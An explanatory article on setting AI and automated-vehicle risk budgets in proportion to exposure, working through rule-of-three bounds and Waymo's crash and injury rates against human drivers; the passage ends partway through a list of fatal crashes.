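# Risk Budgets Scaled to Exposure in the Early Deployment of New AI Systems

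## What is a risk budget, and why scale it to exposure?

A risk budget is an amount of harm that a company, a regulator or a hospital agrees in advance to tolerate from a technology. Scaling the budget to exposure means setting it in proportion to how much people use the technology, for example as a number of injuries per million hours of driving instead of a fixed total. Engineers set risk budgets for web services and driverless cars, and medicine and aviation limit the early use of new drugs and aircraft for related reasons. Researchers have begun to propose risk budgets for AI agents, which are programs built around an AI model that carry out tasks by using software tools (to send emails, edit files or make purchases, for example) without a person directing each step.

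### The basic terms

A medical example introduces the terms. Before some scans, radiologists inject a dye, called a contrast agent, to make blood vessels visible. Suppose the standard dye causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye comes onto the market, and the first report on it covers 167 patients, none of whom reacted. The statisticians J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand made up this case in 1983, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) revisited it in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*.

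The harm event in this example is a serious reaction. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur. Here it is the number of patients injected; elsewhere it may be miles, flight hours or tasks. The harm rate is the number of events divided by exposure, which for the old dye is 1.5 per 1,000 patients. This is also the new dye's incumbent baseline, which is the harm rate of whatever the new technology would replace, under comparable conditions. A severity class is a group of harms that whoever sets the budget treats as equally bad. Serious reactions would form one class and passing nausea another, with a far larger allowance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on AI agents that work across organisations, applies the same reasoning to software, accepting that a higher failure rate may be tolerable where the potential harm is minor.

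In practice, people disagree about how to define each of these terms. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the definitions in the main vehicle standards. In ISO 26262, the general standard for safety-related electronics in cars, harm means physical injury to people. In UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, a loss can also be damage to property or the environment. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of its crews. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents injured a person, so it is possible that none of them count as harm under ISO 26262.

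"Comparable conditions" is just as hard to define. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams. They point out that a carmaker who confines a system to easier roads may face a stricter target, because human drivers also crash less there. Measuring exposure in hours is a problem too, because an hour on an empty road counts the same as an hour outside a school. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) breaks the probability of harm into how often hazards arise, how long the system operates where they could hurt someone, and how likely it is that a dangerous event can still be controlled, and a count of hours measures only the second of these.

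### Two ideas under one name

People use "risk budget" for two different things. In the first, allowed harm grows with use:

allowed events = rate cap × exposure

Software companies routinely use risk budgets that scale with exposure. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template from Google's reliability engineers, describes an online game that must answer 99.9% of requests correctly. If players send 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, the team is allowed 1,000 errors; with twice the traffic, it is allowed 2,000. The permitted error rate is therefore the same in a quiet month as in a busy one. If the team exceeds its budget, it halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

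The second idea is to expand allowed use as evidence accumulates. A hospital might give the new dye to 200 patients and look at the results before offering it to 2,000. This approach limits exposure itself, usually through stage gates, which are points in a rollout where use may expand only if specified evidence is available. The dye needs a lot of this gating because 167 patients can reveal little, while Google's game needs little of it because a million requests arrive in a month and errors show up at once.

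### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose that harm events happen independently of one another, at a constant rate λ per use. After n uses the expected number of events is λn. The actual number varies by luck, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count k:

P(k events in n uses) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). The formula depends only on the product λn, so the same rate can be stated for different amounts of exposure. In an example from ASTM, the standards organisation, 12 blemishes per 100 square feet of paper is the same rate as 30 per 250 square feet.

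When there are no events, the formula reduces to e^(−λn). If the new dye were exactly as dangerous as the old one, 167 patients would produce 0.25 serious reactions on average, and the chance of seeing none would be 78%. If it were five times as dangerous, the chance of seeing none would still be 29%. A report of no serious reactions is therefore likely even if the new dye is no safer than the old one, and quite possible if it is much more dangerous.

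How much worse? The usual convention is to ask which rate would make a clean record a one-in-twenty surprise:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0, so λ ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate after n uses without an event is about 3/n. This bound is the highest rate still compatible with the record at that level of confidence. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from the new keyhole operations. They recommend it for n above 30.

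For the 167 patients, the bound is 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's rate. With no reactions in 1,000 patients, it would be 0.3%, still twice the old rate. The radiologists would need 2,000 patients without a reaction to bring the bound down to the old dye's rate, and rarer harms, such as road deaths, require much larger exposure. If one event occurs, the same Poisson calculation gives a bound of about 4.7/n.

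The bound is easy to misread as an estimate. Winkler and colleagues raise roughly this objection and propose a Bayesian alternative, which starts with a prior, a statement of what one believed before the data, and updates it. In their example, a doctor expects the new dye to match the old one's 0.15% rate and is 95% sure that the new dye's rate is below 0.75%. They calculate that this belief carries only as much weight as evidence from 28 patients. After 167 patients with no reactions, the doctor's 95% limit is 0.11%, which is about a sixteenth of the rule of three's limit and lower than the old dye's known rate.

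Nearly all of this large gap comes from assuming that the new contrast agent resembles the old one. That assumption is reasonable for a second contrast agent, but it is the point in dispute for an AI system with no close predecessor. Starting from a prior meant to express no opinion doesn't help either, since Winkler and colleagues show that the common candidates put the limit anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%. So the rule of three seems a sensible default for setting a budget for such a system, as long as it isn't treated as a forecast.

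Comparing the two kinds of budget shows why the second is needed. If a health service capped the new dye's rate of serious reactions at the old dye's rate and gave the new dye to a million patients, the cap would allow 1,500 serious reactions. But the record of 167 patients is compatible with 18,000 such reactions.

*CORA* (2026), a method for AI agents that operate phone apps, has both ideas inside one formula. The user picks a budget, for instance 1% harmful actions. The method scores each action the agent proposes for risk and lets it go ahead only if the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the developers take n test actions already marked harmful or harmless and require that

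(harmful actions let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.01

Because of the added 1, no threshold qualifies until the test set holds at least 99 actions, even if all of them are harmless. The guarantee is weaker than a 95% confidence bound because it covers only the average rate of harmful actions. By the rule of three, 99 trials with no harmful actions give a 95% upper bound of about 3%. The guarantee also holds only while future actions resemble the tested ones. The formula counts every harmful action as 1, so muting a conversation counts as much as emptying a bank account.

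### A separate budget for each severity

Automated driving has the most developed answer to that last problem. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) proposed a strict frequency limit for each severity class. Under ISO 26262, engineers list hazards and driving situations and rate each combination. Warg and colleagues, several of whom worked for companies developing automated cars, argue that this method fails when the car drives itself. The list of situations is practically endless, and the car's own decisions determine which situations it meets. For example, a car that slows down early seldom needs to brake hard.

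The engineers instead start from outcomes and set a maximum frequency for each class. They then sort every conceivable incident into exactly one type and estimate what share of each type ends in which class. The norm holds if, in every class, the contributions of all incident types add up to less than the limit. In one of their made-up examples, 70% of low-speed collisions with pedestrians and cyclists cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. Ten such collisions in a billion hours would count as 7 events toward the limit for light injuries and 3 toward the limit for moderate ones. Other classes cover incidents without injury, such as passing so close that a pedestrian has to jump aside.

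Figures from Werling and colleagues are enough for a small worked norm. For the sake of illustration they take human drivers to cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, and they ask that an automated system beat the human rate by some safety factor at every level of injury. With a factor of two, and keeping the classes separate, the budget looks like this:

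| Severity class | Human baseline, per billion hours | Cap, per billion hours | Allowed in 10 million hours | Allowed in 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight injury | 750 | 375 | 3.75 | 37.5 |
| Severe injury | 140 | 70 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Death | 10 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The columns on the right show the first kind of budget, which is the rate cap multiplied by exposure. Early on, this budget allows only a small fraction of one death. A single death in the first 10 million hours would be twenty times the allowance, but a fleet that exactly met the cap would still have about a 5% chance of causing at least one in that time.

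A risk budget can set a separate limit for each severity class or a single limit on total risk. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI systems, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm, which combines likelihood and severity into one number. If a carmaker had to meet only a limit on that total, it could offset an extra death by preventing enough bruises. Strict limits for each class rule out that trade, but each limit must then be verified, which is hardest for the rarest events.

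An hourly limit has to be translated into something a car can act on. In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) sort collisions with pedestrians by impact speed, which tracks injury closely. They allow one collision per 100,000 hours below 10 km/h and tighten the limit tenfold with each further 10 km/h, down to one per billion hours above 40 km/h. They assume that a car doing 50 km/h in town meets a pedestrian on the road once in 1,000 hours, so it may hit the pedestrian at above 40 km/h in at most one encounter in a million. On a highway, where they assume encounters are a thousand times rarer, the same hourly limit allows such a collision in one encounter in a thousand. Gyllenhammar's more recent *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs* would have the car make this kind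 of comparison as it drives and adjust its manoeuvres to stay within the norm.

Warg and colleagues expect people to balk at a document that states how many deaths per hour are acceptable. They reply that existing standards imply such numbers without stating them. They leave the choice of numbers open because they consider it partly political. They also note that a limit on totals doesn't restrict who gets hurt. If children turned out to be harder to avoid, a fleet could meet its cap on deaths even though every victim was a child. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when several rule-of-three bounds are combined, so a norm with dozens of incident types, each entered at its upper bound, can seem violated when the system actually meets it.

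### What is special about a young technology

For human driving or the old dye, exposure is so large that the rate is nearly known, and a budget amounts to bookkeeping. A young technology has little exposure, so its rate is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, as with the 167 patients. The technology also keeps changing. The n in 3/n counts uses of one design, so if engineers replace a component after 500 of 1,000 clean uses, strictly only the last 500 count, and the bound doubles to 6 in 1,000. Counting this strictly is reasonable, since Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. For AI, according to *CENTRY*, risk can shift with the data, the computing resources, the algorithm or the conditions of deployment, so it is not a property of the model alone. *agent-risk* (2026) accordingly treats a change to an agent, and not just the agent, as something to assess.

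Exposure can also grow quickly. If use doubles every month, next month's exposure will roughly equal all exposure to date. A harm rate too low to detect in the record so far would then produce about as many victims next month as in the technology's entire history, and twice as many the month after. A software company can release a new agent to all its customers in one afternoon, whereas a carmaker has to build the cars first.

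## Why do raw counts of harm mislead?

Raw crash counts give a misleading picture of the safety of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. In 2022 its driverless cars had no crashes that an ordinary motorist would have reported to the police, in 2023 they had 16, and in 2024 they had 47. Someone who saw only these counts would think that the cars started out perfectly safe and became more dangerous every year, but the mileage supports neither conclusion.

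| Year | Driverless miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Human drivers, same areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.33 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.42 |
| 2022 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 3.81 |
| 2023 | 9.12 | 16 | 1.75 | 4.09 |
| 2024 | 39.99 | 47 | 1.18 | 4.02 |

These figures come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. The fleet had no crashes in 2022, but it drove only half a million miles. Human drivers would have averaged about two crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the same crash rate would have had roughly a 13% chance of having none. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the fleet's crash rate was 5.7 per million miles, which is worse than the human rate. In 2024 the crashes tripled but the miles more than quadrupled, so the rate fell by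 a third. That fall could be due to luck, but nothing here suggests that the cars got worse.

A count of deaths is even easier to misread. Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles of the study, but human drivers would have averaged only 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

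Counts also mislead when used to compare companies. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, had 38 such driverless crashes in 2023, while Waymo had 16. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage for Cruise, so they could not say which fleet crashed more often per mile. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same point about driver-assistance systems, where Tesla accounts for most of the crash reports largely because it has so many cars on the road.

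### How the insurers' institute matched the two records

Researchers have to decide what counts as a crash before they can calculate a crash rate. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required operators of automated cars to report their crashes. Until June 2025 the requirement covered almost any physical contact. But crash statistics for human drivers come mainly from police reports, and these drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported.

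Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They dropped another 241, mostly because the incident happened off public roads, because a human was driving, or because it wasn't really a crash (one car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot). For each of the remaining 736, they read the operator's written account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes if an airbag had deployed. When someone complained of pain but then left the scene, the researchers usually answered no. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the disputed cases.

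They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577. To be cautious, they counted every maybe as a yes, which gave 159 crashes. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered just under 50 million miles. Human drivers had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles in the same areas, leaving out motorways, where Waymo did not yet drive. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes.

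The size of the rate depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. Waymo's driverless cars account for 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting all 372 gives 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, while counting only the 25 definite yeses gives 0.5. The finding that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate depends less on their judgement. For the two rates to be equal, the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 incidents that they coded as no.

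One of the checks by Teoh and colleagues shows that they probably dismissed some crashes wrongly. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes they coded as "no". That group is so large that this comes to about 92 crashes, around half of all those with police involvement. If the same share holds for Waymo's driverless cars, adding these cases back would raise the count from 64 to about 113, still leaving Waymo's rate 44% below the human one. Teoh and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the check. Police were involved in only 68% of the crashes coded as a definite "yes", so they think their method may overstate how many of these crashes reach the police.

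Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, repeated the coding with a language model and a written rubric. The model marked 26.8% of incidents as yes or maybe, against 21.6% for the human coders. Jang also found 512 cases in which the tick-box part of the federal form named a police agency. In 237 of these, the model marked no because the written account never mentioned the police. The companies write these accounts, so the details they choose to include affect what a coder can see.

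The results by city show how quickly a rate becomes unreliable when exposure is small.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

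Austin looks like the exception, but it had too few crashes to be informative by itself. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate there 4% above that of human drivers, based on two Waymo crashes where human drivers would have averaged about 1.9. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been about 48% lower than that of human drivers, and with one more, about 55% higher.

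Pooling the cities could also have distorted the total, because more than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix and only a tenth were in Los Angeles, where humans drove about 40% of theirs. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's share of miles in each city lowers the human figure from 4.06 to about 3.84 and shrinks the gap by only one percentage point.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a comparison of its own, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It avoids the question of what people report to the police by counting outcomes that are easier to identify, mainly injuries and airbag deployments. The headline is that Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer. The counts behind a percentage like this matter for a risk budget, and they are easy to recover. If 841 is 82.12% of the expected number,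 then

expected = 841 / 0.8212 ≈ 1,024, and observed = 1,024 − 841 = 183

Multiplying Waymo's rates for each city by its miles there gives the same totals.

| City | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes observed | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 180 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 55 | 553 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 167 | −65% |
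| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 68 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 56 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

Austin no longer stands out now that it has 38 times the exposure, though this comparison counts injury crashes rather than the police-reportable crashes in the earlier table.

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, a reduction of 94.82%. The same calculation gives 58 expected and 3 observed, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Two decimal places are far too precise for a count of three, since one more crash would turn 95% into 93%. The conclusion still holds up well, because even the 95% upper bound for three events, about 7.8, is 87% below the expected number. The count could also rise without any new crash, because Waymo takes injury severity from police reports and marks a case as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by publication.

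Waymo describes its record as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver," according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). In the IIHS study, the ratio is about 19 for serious injuries, 5.6 for all injuries and 3 for police-reportable crashes. None of these figures is wrong, but a regulator who wrote "ten times safer" into a budget without naming a severity class would leave its meaning open to dispute.

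### Ways for a rate to mislead

Dividing by miles removes the crudest error, but the numerator, the denominator and the human baseline can each go wrong.

#### What enters the count

Raw counts of harm can change because reporting rules change. From June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of crashes with no injury and less than $1,000 of damage, unless the automated car was the only vehicle involved or had struck something. According to its release notes, Waymo (2025) then stopped comparing its rate for all crashes, however minor, with the human rate. No human crash records use the same threshold. Someone who plotted the raw federal reports over time could mistake the effect of the new rule for an improvement in driving.

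Waymo has also revised its definition of an injury crash. It originally left out crashes where the federal form listed the injury's severity as unknown. After two outside readers contacted Waymo about the data, it reviewed the written accounts and reclassified several crashes as injury crashes. In one of them, a minibike had thrown its rider and then tumbled into the path of a Waymo car.

A mismatch of units can mislead more than either of these. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022 Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the second figure is the right baseline. Using the first would overstate the robotaxis' crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of 1.8. *Risk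 Assessment of Autonomous Driving* uses a human baseline of about 2.1 per million miles, which counts crashes rather than vehicles.

#### Which roads and which humans

Robotaxis often drive downtown because that is where the passengers are. Suppose that human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, for an average of 2.8. A fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown would have a rate of 4.8 if it drove as well as human drivers, so 4.8 is the fair benchmark.

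Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each city into cells of about half a square mile and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its cars drive there. When it introduced the method in October 2024, the human benchmark rose by 29% for injury crashes and 18% for airbag deployments. The higher benchmark makes Waymo's safety record look better, but without the adjustment the record would have looked unfairly poor because its cars serve busy streets.

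Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the rate at 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police, which multiplies the police figure by about 1.47. This correction explains nearly all of the difference between the two benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is still about 3.6 times as high after accounting for it. The most likely explanation for the remaining gap is geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo drove mainly in the dense city.

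Waymo's approach seems better in principle, but under it San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Replacing that benchmark with the IIHS figure, corrected for unreported injuries, lowers the expected total from 1,024 to about 625. Waymo's 183 would then be 71% fewer instead of 82%, a substantial change that doesn't reverse the result.

Speed is harder to adjust for. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), the engineering professor Henry Liu objects that it isn't fair to compare Waymo's cars with ordinary human driving, because the cars have mostly driven on urban streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Both comparisons leave out motorways, which answers part of the objection, but a difference remains within cities. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph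 or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. The researchers could not correct for this because nobody has the miles broken down by speed limit.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a picture of how people actually drive, but they add that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo likewise calls the average the status quo and says that the number of miles driven by sober, attentive people is unknown. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a stricter comparison, based on insurance data from 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the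 gap.

#### Empty cars and remote helpers

A robotaxi driving to pick up a passenger has no occupants who could be hurt. Philip Koopman told Zipper that he would expect robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to occupants as ordinary taxis. If both spend half their time without a passenger, a robotaxi carries an average of 0.5 people, compared with 1.5 for a taxi with a driver.

Jang used crash records to estimate how much empty cars lower the share of driverless crashes that injure someone. About 28% of the driverless crashes in the sample caused an injury, compared with 66% of the crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had someone inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. This figure is rough because occupied trips may also differ in route and time of day.

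Waymo's best reply is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its figures imply about 80 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, against 437 expected. That is also an 82% reduction, and empty seats can't explain it. An empty car that hurts nobody still benefits the public, unless robotaxis add so much traffic that total injuries rise while the rate per mile falls.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, raises the separate problem that people in remote centres help the cars when they are stuck. Waymo answers that an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. That doesn't fully address the problem, because the crash rate depends on both the cars and their helpers. If the company doubled its fleet without hiring more helpers, the old rate might no longer apply.

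#### Involvement and fault

Waymo and IIHS count every crash that a car is involved in, even if another driver hit it while it was waiting at a red light. In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars were or may have been the main contributor in only 10 of their 64 crashes. Dividing those 10 by the miles driven and comparing the result with the rate for all human crashes would give a reduction of 95%, but this figure is meaningless because the human total also includes crashes that the driver didn't cause.

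A count of involvement also includes crashes that a car provokes without striking anything, for instance by braking so abruptly that the driver behind can't stop. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, though with only 13 such crashes it is just possible that there is no real difference. So there is little sign that the cars provoke rear-end crashes, and it would be reasonable to count involvement in a budget and leave fault to investigators.

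Judgements of fault are also easier for a company to influence. Jang compared the language model's classifications of the written accounts with the contact points on the federal form. The contact points indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The model classified only 7 of these the same way, although it was instructed to ignore blame.

#### Whose miles, and which software?

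The law requires companies to report crashes but not miles. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders can therefore calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, and the mileage they divide by comes from the company whose safety is in question. Liu told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that anyone can download the crash data, and that outside reviewers regularly check it and have occasionally found errors.

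The reply is convincing for crashes, but it doesn't settle whether the mileage is accurate. For the 64 crashes in the IIHS study to match the human rate, Waymo would have had to drive only 16 million miles while reporting 50 million. An exaggeration of that size seems unlikely, and the IIHS study has since provided some of the independent analysis that Liu wanted. Teoh and colleagues still ask for mandatory mileage reports by month and location, because reading every account by hand, as they did, can't keep up with fleets that grow this fast.

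Liu and Koopman also question whether old miles should count at all. Waymo updates its software often, and Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after each major update. Waymo pools data from different versions because smaller samples would weaken the statistics, and says that it tests every release before using it. But its fleet now drives so much that a reset would weaken them less than it once did. By the end of March 2026 Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles, and its figures implied three serious-injury crashes, against about 50 expected. Three months later the figures still implied three. Waymo had driven some 50 million more miles, as many as in the entire IIHS study, apparently without another such crash, when human drivers would have had about eight. A few police reports may still be outstanding, but a quarter's driving is now enough to detect a large increase in the rate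 of serious injuries, though far too little to detect one in the rate of deaths.

Even with good mileage data, a crash rate misses some harms. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, point out in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without a crash. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked major intersections. The same month, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. Neither problem counts toward the crash rate unless a collision follows, so each would need its own severity class and measure of exposure.

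### Tallies of AI incidents

The federal crash file is an unusually good tally of AI incidents because the law requires companies to report to it. Jang counted 2,450 distinct incidents in it up to August 2026, after removing duplicates and cases that didn't qualify. Only 828 of them date from before 2025. The pace has since risen from about 20 a month to about 80, even though the regulator relaxed the reporting rules in mid-2025.

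Waymo alone drove more than four times as far between January 2025 and June 2026 as in all the years before, so this fourfold increase may reflect more driving rather than more danger. The other companies' mileage is mostly unknown, so nobody can turn the total into a rate for the industry. Jang therefore compares only the mix of crashes, such as the share that involve a single vehicle, and says this can't show whether automated cars crash more or less often than people do.

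Records for AI in general are much thinner. The best-known tally is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that editors compile largely from news reports. Stanford University's AI Index drew on it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. If journalists and editors were equally thorough in both years, the harm rate fell only if people's use of AI grew by more than 56%. The database doesn't record use, so we can't tell from it whether the rate rose or fell.

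The database's numerator is also less stable than the crash file's. A journalist has to notice an incident, and then someone has to submit it. Growing public interest in AI could raise the count without any additional harm, and the count could fall once a type of failure is too familiar to be news. A fabricated legal citation and a death can each be one entry. The database can show that a type of failure has happened at least once, and often how it happened, which helps anyone drawing up severity classes. It can't be used to rank companies, since at the same harm rate a company with ten times as many users would have about ten times as many entries.

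## How much use does it take to show that a system is safe enough?

Waymo's cars have driven far enough for a firm comparison with human drivers on injuries, but not on deaths. Americans now drive almost 100 million miles for each death on the road, so even a large fleet gives researchers very few deaths to count. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. At the time, Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

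### The RAND calculation

In 2013 the American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock begin with the most favourable case, a fleet that kills nobody. Their calculation amounts to the rule of three solved for exposure:

n ≈ 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required distance also depends on the confidence level. At 50%, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, the 3 becomes 0.69 and the distance falls to 64 million miles. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the distance rises to 422 million miles.

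A single death raises the number of miles a fleet must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles. It would have a 5% chance of no deaths over that distance, but a 20% chance of at most one, which is too high to rule such a fleet out. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 435 million miles, over which human drivers would average 4.7 deaths. After two deaths, the requirement is 578 million miles. Many fleets that are safer than human drivers would face these higher requirements, since a fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

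Showing that a fleet is modestly better than human drivers takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock give these distances, all at 95% confidence:

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
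| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

To see where the 11 billion comes from, suppose that a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would average 124 deaths and the fleet 99. Luck typically moves a count of 99 by about 10 in either direction, so a gap of 25 is just wide enough to recognise. The formula is

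n = λ_fleet × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ_human − λ_fleet))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a fleet that really is 20% safer an 80% chance of passing. Without the second number, the requirement falls to 5 billion miles, but a fleet that much safer would fail half the time. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, small improvements take far more miles to show. A 5% improvement requires 215 billion miles.

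A large improvement takes much less driving to demonstrate. The formula's approximation is inaccurate when deaths are few, so this example uses the exact Poisson calculation. Suppose a fleet has 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, similar to Waymo's reduction in injury crashes. Over 578 million miles, it would average 1.3 deaths and have an 87% chance of two or fewer. Two or fewer deaths would be enough to show that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

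Kalra and Paddock thought even their own figures were optimistic, because they treated the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so if it takes decades to collect enough evidence on a fleet, the human rate used for comparison may be out of date by then. They concluded that developers could not determine their vehicles' death rate by test-driving before release, and recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

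Waymo drove some 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice what their hundred-car fleet would cover in a year. At that pace, driving 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years, whereas American drivers together cover that distance in little more than a day. Evidence on deaths therefore accumulates quickly only once a technology is in very wide use, which is too late to help decide whether to allow that use.

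### Waymo's mileage and the deaths so far

Whether Waymo has driven far enough depends on which current estimate of the human death rate one uses. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the rate at 1.02 per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles without a death. Waymo's 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 are 22 million short, or about six weeks' driving. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) gives 1.10 for the whole of 2025, which would leave Waymo only a million miles short. The non-profit National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the first half of 2026, and by that figure Waymo has already driven far enough.

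All three calculations assume that nobody has died. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) lists three fatal crashes involving a Waymo through August 2026. Reyes is a Texas injury lawyer with a stake in the subject, but does not claim that Waymo caused any of the crashes.

- In San Francisco on 19 January 2025, a Waymo was one of several vehicles in a collision. Early reports did not blame it. NBC Bay Area described this as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
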